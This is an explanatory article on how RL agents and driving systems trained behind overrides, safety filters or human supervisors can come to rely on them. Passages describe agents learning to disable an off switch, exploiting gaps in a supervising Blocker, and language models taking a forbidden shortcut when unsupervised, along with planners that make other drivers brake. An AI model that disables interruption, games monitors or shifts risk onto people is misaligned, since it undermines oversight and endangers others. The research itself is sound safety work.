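Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the rescued trips is likely to introduce a bias of its own. In the example, deleting them would leave 500 passes with steering and 25 with drifting. The penalty for drifting would be correct, but the narrow lane would appear to earn 7.05 on average, even though the car would average −2 there on its own.

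### The off switch and the whisky

Designers sometimes want an agent to ignore overrides. In Leike and colleagues' Off-Switch world, an agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way, it crosses a tile where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. It can take a longer path to press a button that disables the interruption, but the researchers wanted it to leave the button alone. After a million steps of training, Rainbow left the button alone, while A2C, an on-policy algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value function, learned to press it.

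In the Whisky-Gold world, an agent walking towards gold worth 50 can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. Drinking it makes the agent choose its actions at random 90% of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent trained with Rainbow drank the whisky. The same network trained with Sarsa's update rule walked around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with four simpler learners and slightly altered grids. The designers wanted agents to leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky, but none of the four did both. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

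In both worlds the executed action differs from the intended one, and an algorithm either takes account of such changes or ignores them. The designers impose the interruption from outside and don't want the agent to work around it. Drunkenness is a lasting change in what the agent can do, so a sensible policy has to plan for it, but Q-learning values the position after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of the same model, notes that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal. Orseau and Armstrong would also want a system to take account of some interruptions. For example, a robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for it.

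Q-learning on executed actions doesn't account for the driver's rescues, so it doesn't learn to reduce them, and this could burden the driver. Suppose the car's steering is worn, so that it drifts half the time even when the policy chooses to steer. Q-learning would still value the narrow lane at 8, and the driver would have to rescue the car on nearly half of its passes. This isn't learned reliance, because Q-learning would choose the narrow lane without a driver too.

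Langlois and Everitt point out that an algorithm can behave well in both worlds if designers decide, for each kind of change, whether to treat it as an override or as part of the environment. For instance, Q-learning would learn to avoid the flask if it recorded the action the agent chose before the whisky altered it. This is harder with a driver on board, because the driver's rescues hide most of the damage that the worn steering would do.

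### From small tables to large models

These theorems apply to learners that store a separate value for every state and action. Large models use neural networks instead, and companies often train language models with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, the usual update follows the average of

Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

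where Gₜ is the reward from step t onwards. For a language model, each action is a token, a short piece of text. The update makes each logged action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it.

The bend shows why an executed-action log gives less protection here. Let p be the probability that the policy drifts. Without a driver, the average reward at the bend is −20p, so the gradient pushes p down with strength 20. With the 95% driver and a log of intended actions, the strength is 1. Logging executed actions leaves it at 1, because a policy gradient adds up the logged cases and only a twentieth of the drifts are logged as drifts. Q-learning averages the cases for each action separately, so it still arrives at 20.

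Many implementations subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from Gₜ. When p is one half and the log records executed actions, this raises the strength to about 2, because the policy now also gets credit for the driver's steering. That is still a tenth of what the strength would be if the car drove alone.

The algorithm can also skip the overridden steps. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical for policy-gradient methods. Without a baseline, the strength is again 1. Even if the algorithm skips the bend, the earlier choice of lane still gets credit for a trip that the driver saved.

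Importance weighting can restore the full lesson in principle. It multiplies each logged case by the ratio of the learner's probability of choosing the action to the supervised system's probability of executing it. If the car intends to drift half the time and the driver catches 95% of drifts, the car executes a drift on 2.5% of passes. Each of these gets a weight of 0.5/0.025 = 20, which brings the strength back to 20. If the driver catches every drift, the log contains no drifts to weight. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) explains that in language models, a few very unlikely tokens can get enormous weights and dominate the update. The common practice of weighting each token only by its own ratio also leaves some bias.

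Experiments with policy gradients and overrides are scarce. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. Their override favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies exploited the override and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54, the worst result. Its behaviour differed from that of every other algorithm, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of it to future work.

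Robots and cars usually have a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, and a safety filter may replace an unsafe angle with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses a resulting problem called action aliasing. Many unsafe actions lead to the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell a slightly unsafe choice from a wildly unsafe one. A reward maximiser is similarly indifferent to its mistakes when a perfect driver corrects them. Action aliasing arises whether engineers treat the filter as part of the environment or build it into the policy, but the policy's gradients lose information more directly in the second design. A common remedy is to penalise the distance between the intended and executed actions.

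Ma and colleagues use a language model to supervise the learner and adjust its actions, and they train a value function on the executed actions instead of using REINFORCE-type policy gradients. Their convergence proof is based on the value of the mixture of learner and supervisor, as in Empirical Sarsa. But their formula for training the network uses actions drawn from the learner's own policy, as in Virtual Sarsa. The two versions could assign very different values to the narrow lane, so a convergence proof for one doesn't show how a learner trained with the other would respond to a supervisor who rescues it.

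*MInTRL* (2026) applies interventions to language model training. A second model replaces parts of the first one's output that it judges to be wrong. For these replacement tokens, the training rule uses a fixed constant where it would normally use the first model's probability of the token. After a set period, the interventions stop and ordinary on-policy training continues. The stated reason is that corrections become less useful as the model improves, while wrong corrections keep doing harm. In the lane example, training without interventions would also expose the policy to the full penalty for drifting, if it still drifted often enough to learn from it.

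Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of the gridworlds without explaining the goals. All four did well in Whisky-Gold. In Off-Switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an interruption that it understood.

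Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. In one world, a forbidden shortcut costs 30 points only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut, and a gap between their visible reward and their safety score remained up to the largest size, 14 billion parameters. Giving credit step by step didn't change this in the smaller models. But that experiment concerns a missing penalty, and none of the four training worlds included an override. It remains to be tested whether a language model trained with GRPO would come to rely on someone who corrects its actions.

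## What happens when a policy trained behind a safety net loses it?

Researchers can test whether protection during training makes a policy more error-prone by training one policy with protection and another without it, then running both unprotected and counting their errors. The definition of learned reliance uses nearly the same comparison. Most experiments of this kind use a safety filter, also called a shield, because software, unlike a human supervisor, can check every step of a long training run.

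### How a filter stands in for a supervisor

A safety filter sits between the policy and the world and uses a model of the surroundings to predict where each action could lead. The filter in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) calculates each action's risk of an accident within a set number of steps, assuming the safest choices afterwards. It blocks every action whose risk is above a threshold, and the policy chooses among the rest. If every action is too risky, the filter allows only the safest. Filters for drones and robots often replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

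Like an alert driver, a safety filter steps in before any harm occurs, so the training data contain no accident. In other ways it is a poor stand-in for a person. It applies the same rule from the first step to the last, and it responds only to dangers included in its model. It blocks a bad action but doesn't finish the task, whereas a person who takes over often does. It also takes up nobody's time, so these experiments can show learned reliance but not offloading, which requires a burden on people.

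### The snake game

Könighofer and colleagues tested their filter on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake moves through corridors and tries to be first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or to make its rival crash. The filter protected one snake from colliding with its rival or its own body.

They trained this snake's policy with deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network) for 270,000 steps under four conditions. The first agent had no filter. The second had a strict filter that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of collision. The third had the same filter and also received a reward of −100 for every move the filter blocked, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. The fourth received the same penalty, but its filter blocked a move only if the risk was above 50%.

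During training, all the agents with filters earned more than the one without. The researchers then ran 1,000 games with each trained agent, first without a filter and then with the strict one. The table shows the wins for a version of the game whose rewards encouraged aggressive play.

| Protection during training | Wins without a filter | Wins with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict filter | 698 | 906 |
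| Strict filter and penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive filter and penalty | 741 | 925 |

The agents performed similarly with the filter on, so a test under protection would have missed the difference. With the filter off, the agent that had trained unprotected won 172 more games than the one that had trained behind the strict filter alone. The definition of learned reliance also allows a comparison between agents trained with and without a penalty for corrections, which differed by 78 wins. Wins are a rough measure of care, because a snake can also lose by eating too slowly, but Könighofer and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted collisions.

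An agent behind a safety filter never experiences the crash that a blocked move would have caused, so the move may look like a safe alternative. When the filter never fails, the theory of overridden actions no longer guarantees that Q-learning will learn the right values.

The penalty of −100 should have taught the agents what they had missed, but it only partly did. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the danger may have been harder to learn because the penalty applied to moves that could lead to a collision later, rather than to moves that immediately caused one. The penalty worked better for a more cautious agent that earned most of its reward by eating apples. When that agent was trained with the strict filter, the penalty clearly reduced its collisions after the filter was removed, although the agent trained without a filter still did best.

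The filters may also have encouraged risky play. In the aggressive version, all three agents with filters focused on cutting off the rival instead of collecting apples at a safe distance. The rewards encouraged this strategy anyway, but a filter makes it much less dangerous to try.

Luck in play is unlikely to explain gaps this large across a thousand games. But the table has only one result for each condition, so it doesn't show how much the wins would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

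### Removing protection suddenly or gradually

The snake agents had no chance to adapt after losing their filter, but Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, let their agents keep learning. They trained agents in six small grid worlds where the agent can't see everything, such as a maze of hidden traps and a room with a faster robot to evade. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, and used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm.

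Carr and colleagues removed the filter from some agents all at once after the first 1,000 episodes. They expected such an agent to be "overly reliant" on the filter, because it would remember some good decisions but still have to learn which actions to avoid. For other agents, they gradually lowered the probability that the filter operated at any given step, from 1 to 0. These agents received the negative reward for unsafe actions increasingly often, while the filter still prevented many other unsafe actions.

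The table shows how often agents broke the safety rules, averaged across the six worlds. An agent could break them at most once per episode.

| Protection | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

The filter blocked all violations while it was on, so the 1,867 violations by agents that lost it suddenly must have occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes. These agents broke the rules in almost half of those episodes. Removing the filter gradually prevented nearly all of these violations.

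But even the agents that lost the filter suddenly ended up with about half as many violations as those that had never had one. This conflicts with the snake result, probably because the tasks were difficult. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a filter, but with one it lasted about 47 and reached the exit. In another world, the agent without a filter learned to stay in a corner, out of reach of the patrolling robots, and never went to the goal. The filter therefore helped agents discover how to do the task at all, which may have outweighed any carelessness it caused.

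Gradual removal lets the learner sometimes experience the results of its own choices, as Orseau and Armstrong's schedule for interruptions does, but their schedule makes the protection more reliable instead of phasing it out. Gradual removal also requires some real accidents. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a filter when it is overcautious and the states it forbids are undesirable but not dangerous. That would rule out teaching a car about pedestrians this way outside a simulator.

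### Leaving the filter in place

If a policy depends on its filter, engineers could leave the filter in place permanently. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) accept that a policy may grow dependent on a filter and perform badly without it, but argue that this is not a problem if the filter also operates when the system is in use.

Their main experiment simulates a small drone that has to follow a figure-eight. The permitted area is 5% smaller than the path, so following the path exactly would take the drone out of bounds. The drone scores up to 250, depending on how closely it keeps to the path. They trained some policies with a filter and a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. The table compares three of these with a policy trained without either.

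| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Training with the filter produced better flying with the filter, which supports their argument. With a light penalty, it also produced a policy that could barely follow the path without the filter. A penalty 100 times as heavy removed this dependence while barely lowering the score. Heavier penalties also reduced the number of violations in flights without the filter, but every policy still broke the safety limits.

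Adding the filter only after training also has a drawback. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents that had a filter throughout with agents that received one after training. It explains that the agents given a filter later may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with it, so its interventions disrupt their work more. Könighofer and colleagues also conclude that a filter should stay on after training.

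This argument is convincing when the safety net is software that covers the relevant dangers and never switches off, but it is weaker when the safety net is a person. A carmaker can require a driver to stay in the seat, but it can't ensure that the driver catches as many errors in the third year as in the first week. The drone policy with the lightest penalty performed well until its protection disappeared, which shows how much can depend on the safety net staying in place.

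### Four and a half hours of human oversight

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues used human supervisors to train agents on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, with the game slowed down, and replaced any action that would lead to a "catastrophe" with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for the action it had tried. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

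The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training and never stopped supervising. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

To see what would happen without blocking, Saunders and colleagues gave other agents only the penalties after human oversight ended. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by taking the forbidden action, so a deliberate gamble could not explain the result.

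The researchers traced the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns from new data. The supervised Pong agent still attempted a forbidden move about 12 times per 1,000 games. After they stopped its learning and made it always choose its most probable action, it attempted none. While it was still learning, its probability of choosing a forbidden move had varied between one in a billion and three in ten, even after it had mastered the game.

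This is good evidence that some agents need continuing protection, but weak evidence of learned reliance. Both groups of agents were penalised for forbidden actions, and forgetting affected the agent still under protection as well as those that had lost it. Agents trained without any protection don't necessarily learn to be careful either. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a filter in a small world with lava learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

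In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for its pursuer in a position that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision.

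The agent had learned where supervision failed, and the game rewarded it for going there. It had not learned to rely on rescue, since nobody had rescued it from these deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

### Robots that people rescue

A result from robot training is more encouraging. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms to do jobs such as inserting memory cards and assembling a shelf. An operator can take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The robot earns a reward when the job succeeds and no penalty for needing help, so one might expect it to learn to rely on the operator.

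In the tasks with published training curves, the share of time that humans controlled the robot fell to zero during training. The finished policies succeeded in all 100 unaided trials of each individual task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Some of this success depended on human corrections. Without them, a robot given 200 demonstrations inserted a memory card in 48% of trials and never fitted a car dashboard.

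The way the operators helped may explain why the robots didn't remain dependent. They intervened often at first and less as the robot improved, much as Carr and colleagues gradually removed their filter. The operators also found that the robot learned faster when they made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore, so that it could fail on its own and receive no reward.

HIL-SERL's developers advise against repeatedly making long interventions that carry the robot through to success. They warn that this inflates the value function, particularly early in training, and can make learning unstable. Liu and colleagues later measured such inflation when they trained HIL-SERL on five tasks of their own. The estimated values of the poor actions before a rescue were 0.019 to 0.114 higher than the discounted reward that followed. That reward included the success the person had secured, so the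 estimates must have been even further above what the robot could have achieved alone.

In these trials, HIL-SERL succeeded only 58% of the time on average, and people controlled the robot for 47.1% of the steps. Liu and colleagues' own method, which lowers the inflated values and also trains the policy directly on the corrections, raised success to 82.5% and reduced the human share to 32.3%. The robots and tasks differed from those in the original study, so HIL-SERL's lower success rate doesn't refute the original results, but it does show that the method doesn't always perform as well. The improvement with Liu and colleagues' method suggests that misplaced credit was part of the problem.

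An inflated value can also have causes other than rescue. *ROVE* addressed the inflated value of a half-wiped board by adding more examples of human recoveries, so an error that calls for less human help in one project can call for more human data in another.

*ROVE* also shows that human interventions can be poor training data. Its robot is a humanoid with jointed hands, and an operator who takes over needs time to match its pose, often hesitating or pulling the hands back. A policy that imitated all the interventions did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations. *ROVE* instead penalizes the robot as much for needing a takeover as for failing outright, and applies the penalty at the point where the operator starts to make progress. Over three rounds of practice, intervention and retraining, unaided success at wiping the board rose from 45% to 80%.

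These robots had to work alone in the final tests, which matters because success during training can be misleading. The HIL-SERL paper notes that people intervened so often and so successfully while training HG-DAgger, an imitation method used for comparison, that its training curve probably overstated what the policy could do. Across all the tasks, imitation policies averaged a 49.7% success rate in the unaided tests.

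### Supervisors who never tire

In the snake game, protected agents were less careful because they had not experienced crashing. The quick worker in the earlier calculation is less careful for a different reason, which is that care takes effort and someone else bears the consequences of its mistakes. None of these experiments both let a policy save effort by leaving errors to people and measured the burden of repairing them. They therefore provide evidence that a policy can learn reliance through missing experience, but little evidence about whether it would use a person's time to save its own.

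They also leave out the gradual decline of human attention. The filters were not subject to it, and the human supervisors in the Atari games were two of the researchers, who worked for a few hours on games slowed down for them. Saunders and colleagues calculated how much longer collecting examples would take with a better agent. At first, their Pong agent produced a catastrophic action about once in every 166 observations, so a person who needed 0.8 seconds per observation could collect the 120 examples the Blocker required in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number would have taken 110 days.

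A person watching for such rare errors would probably miss some. No experiment here lets supervision weaken as the policy improves and then retrains the policy on the errors the supervisors missed.

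## Do driving systems learn to leave the hard moments to people?

Supervisors and other road users can both compensate for a self-driving car's errors. A supervisor, at the wheel or in a remote office, can take control of the car, but other road users can only brake, swerve or wait. Although either response can keep the trip uneventful, a takeover appears in the training data with a time stamp, whereas another driver's braking looks like ordinary traffic.

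Researchers have explained how a driving policy could learn to depend on either group, and have tested parts of that explanation in simulators. None of the studies or company disclosures discussed below shows that a fleet on public roads has learned to do this.

### Half mistake, half rescue

When engineers use imitation to retrain a driving model like the one Ren and colleagues studied, they treat the path the car followed in the six seconds after each recorded moment as the right answer. If a person took control three seconds into that path, the right answer consists of three seconds of the model's own driving followed by three seconds of the person's.

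Suppose a worker steps into the road at second 0. A careful driver would move left at second 1, but the supervisor gives the car a chance to react and swerves at second 3. The training target for second 0 is then three seconds of driving straight ahead followed by a swerve. The targets for seconds 1 and 2 also begin straight ahead, and only the target for second 3 begins with the swerve. A model that copied these targets exactly would swerve at second 3, as late as the supervisor. A distracted supervisor would take over even later, and a model trained on those records would learn to react later too.

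The car also replans constantly, so it drives only the start of each plan. Every target from before the takeover starts with the car's own mistake and ends with the human's driving. The car would carry out the mistake, then switch to a new plan before reaching the human's part.

The car gains nothing by waiting. It would react late simply because the records contain late reactions.

### Moving the rescue earlier

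Ren and colleagues collected recordings of takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. After removing damaged ones, they had 11,162 takeover segments containing about four million usable frames. Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.

Their method looks for a better target for each moment in the six seconds before a takeover. It first creates versions of the recorded path in which the person's correction begins earlier. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds after the current moment, a shifted path consists of the points

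p(s + Δ) − p(Δ),

where Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. In other words, it skips the first Δ seconds of the record and starts the rest from where the car is now. With Δ = 2, the swerve at second 3 becomes a swerve at second 1. The researchers reject a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees.

An earlier correction can still be bad. For example, some shifted paths left the drivable area on a curved ramp and in a right turn at night. The researchers therefore add the deployed model's own 32 plans and three random variations of each, for a total of 134 candidates including the recorded path.

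A second network then scores the candidates. It is trained to favour the one closest to the path that was driven, but this training term has only a tenth of its usual weight in the six seconds before a takeover. For those seconds, a separate term lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives. The method replaces a target only if another candidate scores more than 0.1 higher, which happened for about a third of the pre-takeover targets in a sample. Replacing targets far more freely made the driving worse.

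The researchers tested the retrained models without a supervisor in difficult scenes reconstructed from takeovers they had kept out of training. The simulator redrew the camera and laser data as the car moved, while the other traffic repeated its recorded movements. To pass, a model had to produce valid plans and avoid hitting vehicles, obstacles or kerbs. The table shows the number of scenes passed, calculated from the published percentages.

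| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Improved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

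In one of these scenes, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The deployed model braked at no more than about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The model trained on improved targets braked earlier, at up to about 3.8 metres per second squared, and came almost to a stop.

Direct imitation passed 26 more scenes than the deployed model. If copying takeover records had mainly taught the car to wait for a rescue, it should have passed fewer. It did pass five fewer of the 245 scenes where another vehicle cut in, which is where a late reaction should matter most, and one fewer of the 49 scenes that involved passing obstacles. Both differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

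Another of the study's comparisons comes closer to testing for learned reliance. The researchers trained a version of their method without the term that lowers the score of driving that led to a takeover, which is much like training without a penalty for needing help. This version passed 456 of 591 scenes, compared with 481 for the full method. Learned reliance would produce a gap in this direction. But the scoring network also learns from the penalty which recorded paths are unreliable, so the version without it may have learned less.

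All these models also started from a model that already made the mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence that training on unedited takeover records is an inefficient way to correct a car's errors, but it gives little reason to think that takeovers caused those errors.

### Which takeovers point to a mistake?

A driver who takes over to stop for coffee isn't correcting a mistake, so training the car to avoid what it was doing at the time would make it drive worse. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such takeovers from real corrections automatically. They analysed 2,843 takeovers from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative ones in a driving simulator.

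The method searches the moments before a takeover for situations the policy rarely encountered in training. A network trained on the policy's past experience predicts where each nearby vehicle or pedestrian could be one second later. If the actual position had a predicted probability below 0.01%, the method marks that moment as the start of the problem. If no position was that unlikely, it classes the takeover as casual and leaves it out of training.

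The method correctly dismissed 2,221 of 2,400 "casual" cases (92.5%), which were frames of normal driving that the researchers treated as if a driver had taken over. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the method handles real drivers who take over on a whim. The method also dismissed 568 of 600 frames in which the car's sensors had missed rubbish on the road, a fault that retraining the driving policy would not fix.

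This filter checks for surprising behaviour by others, so it could miss learned reliance. If a car habitually passes too close to pedestrians who walk as expected, and its driver habitually steers away, the filter would detect nothing surprising and could discard the takeovers as casual, even though they are the best evidence of the car's unsafe driving.

Zhou and colleagues also tested when practice should begin. They retrained a policy by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5% of the rebuilt cases and tested it on all of them. The cases included cyclists and pedestrians rushing across the road and vehicles cutting in. When practice began at the moment of takeover, the policy barely improved, because the situation had usually gone wrong earlier. When practice began at the surprise, the policy passed 82% of the crossing cases and 81% of the cut-ins. Replaying the logs gave pass rates of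 55% and 58%. Starting at a random moment made the car overly cautious, and it got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases.

A company can also ask drivers why they took over. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported in May 2026 that Tesla had started requiring drivers to categorise every takeover from its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to TeslaMagz, the choices are Preference, Comfort, Critical and Navigation. A truthful "Critical" would mark the repeated near misses that a search for surprises could overlook. But the driver has to answer soon after a tense moment, and the menu doesn't record how long the car had been getting into trouble.

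### Learning from the second before

The last second before a takeover is hard to use for training because nobody demonstrated the right driving in it. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses text to make up for the missing demonstrations. Its driving model, TakeVLA, writes a short statement of what it should do and why, then plans a path based on that statement.

In the simulator, the supervisor is a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the traffic. It takes over for 2.5 seconds if a crash is less than a second away, if the model fails to slow down behind another vehicle, or if the car gets stuck. The researchers train the model to write a warning for the second before the takeover, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". They leave the driving in that second out of the training targets so that the model isn't trained to copy the mistake.

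They measured the effect by time to collision, which is the distance to something ahead divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. The table shows the average after one round of training, and each row adds a step to the row above.

| Training | Time to collision | Routes completed without violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.23 s | 64.84% |
| Takeover driving added | 7.56 s | 68.52% |
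| More urgent wording added | 7.53 s | 68.04% |
| Warnings before the takeover added | 7.99 s | 68.35% |
| Practice in reconstructed scenes added | 8.16 s | 68.81% |

Takeover driving alone increased the car's safety margin, whereas learned reliance would reduce it. The warnings increased the margin further but hardly changed the share of routes completed. After three rounds, that share had risen to 73.73%.

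A program that always intervenes by the same rules is an unusually good supervisor, because it acts without delay and never takes over for reasons unrelated to driving mistakes. Gao and colleagues' results therefore show what training can gain from takeovers under favourable conditions. Even under these conditions, more takeover data did not always help. The model drove best when takeovers made up a fifth of its training samples, and worst when they made up all of them.

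Another method marks the car's overridden action as bad. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the human's action a value of 1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. The algorithm then passes these values back to earlier moments, using a next action drawn from the car's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Actions that lead the car into a situation it handles badly can therefore get a low value, even if a person always rescued it there. With plain imitation, those actions would have counted as part of a good trip.

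### When other drivers make room

Other road users also correct a car's errors, but there is no takeover to show when this happens. If a car pulls out too soon and an oncoming driver brakes, the first car's log may show a quick, safe turn.

Villaflor and colleagues explained optimism bias with a choice that can also describe this junction. Pulling out gives a reward of 10 if the other driver brakes and −10 if not, while waiting gives 6 or 4, depending on how long the gap takes to appear. If the two outcomes of each choice are equally likely, waiting is better on average.

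Suppose the training data come from 400 trips in which the car chose at random, with 100 trips for each ending. All 100 trips that earned 10 began with pulling out, so

P(pull out | reward of 10) = 100/100 = 1.

Decision Transformer, when asked for a reward of 10, would therefore pull out even if the other driver had braked in only 2 of the 200 trips in which the car pulled out, because both trips that earned 10 would still have begun that way. The 198 trips in which the other driver didn't brake would not change its choice.

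Trajectory Transformer, another sequence model, has the same fault for a different reason. It predicts many ways the trip could continue and picks the one with the highest reward. It therefore chooses the other driver's behaviour as well as the car's, although the car controls only its own.

Villaflor and colleagues' remedy is to train separate models of the car's options and of the traffic. The car then chooses the option i that achieves

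maxᵢ minⱼ Rᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢⱼ is the predicted reward if the traffic responds in way j. The worst result is −10 for pulling out and 4 for waiting, so the car waits.

They tested this in a simple simulation of one car following another for ten seconds. Half the time, the car in front braked hard at the last moment to stop just short of a mark 70 metres down the road. The following car earned one point per metre and lost 100 points for a crash. Decision Transformer, set to aim for the highest reward in its data, crashed every time the car in front braked and averaged 28.5 points. The cautious method never crashed and averaged 78.5, almost the same as the best driver in the training data.

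Larger simulations gave less clear results. In a suburban town, Decision Transformer with the same ambitious request completed 92.0% of routes and Trajectory Transformer completed 89.0%, compared with 95.3% for plain imitation and 96.3% for the cautious method. But Decision Transformer's results varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs. In a harder test with lane changes and pedestrians, it had 1.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.6 for plain imitation. Optimism bias is therefore a real fault in these models' reasoning, but the models that have it aren't always the most dangerous.

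The car in front also braked or sped up regardless of what the follower did. The experiment shows that a model can treat luck as a result of its own actions, but no other driver was correcting the model's errors. To detect learned reliance on other drivers, researchers would have to train one model in traffic that makes way for it and another in traffic that doesn't, then compare their errors.

### Planning around other people's brakes

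Some planners assume that people will react because their designers wanted them to. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the complaint that a car which only tries to stay out of everyone's way drives too defensively. As Sadigh and colleagues set it out on a poster, their planner chooses the car's actions u_R to maximise

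R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R)).

Here x₀ is the starting situation, R_R is the car's reward and u_H* is the human driver's predicted response to the car's actions. The planner predicts that response by assuming that the driver also maximises a reward, which the researchers estimated from examples of human driving.

The planner merged behind the other car when it treated that car as a moving obstacle, but merged in front when it used the prediction that the driver would brake in response. It also blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get another driver to go first. These manoeuvres came from the optimisation, and nobody had programmed them. A study with human drivers suggested that people responded as intended.

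In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to drivers whose style or attention the car doesn't know. The car can edge forward at a junction and use the other driver's reaction to estimate whether it can go. They found this more efficient than passively watching the driver.

Human drivers do similar things. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of this research, gives the example of a driver who nudges into a lane so that the cars already there slow down. The paper presents the approach as a way to steer people towards safer outcomes. In dense traffic, a car that never relied on anyone to make room might be unable to merge.

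*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) objects that planning of this kind is starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposes that cars also plan for courtesy to other drivers. The disagreement depends partly on what R_R includes. If it counts collisions and the car's own delay but leaves out the other driver's delay and fright, then merging in front doesn't reduce the car's reward as long as the other driver brakes. The same omission made quick work look better in the earlier calculation.

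This kind of reliance is neither designed nor learned in the senses used so far. The other driver has not agreed to correct the car, and engineers wrote the expected response into the planner, so it did not come from corrections during training. The reliance can still move risk onto people, particularly if the driver behind is looking at a phone when the car merges.

### Watching people yield and making them yield

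A planner that counts on other drivers' reactions needs to predict them correctly. Conditional behaviour prediction, a common way of learning to do this from recorded traffic, overstates the car's influence on other drivers. A network learns how other road users moved when one car followed a given path, and engineers can then use it to predict how others will respond to a planned path. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, by Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, describes models of this kind developed at the driverless taxi company Waymo for lane changes, merges and turns across traffic.

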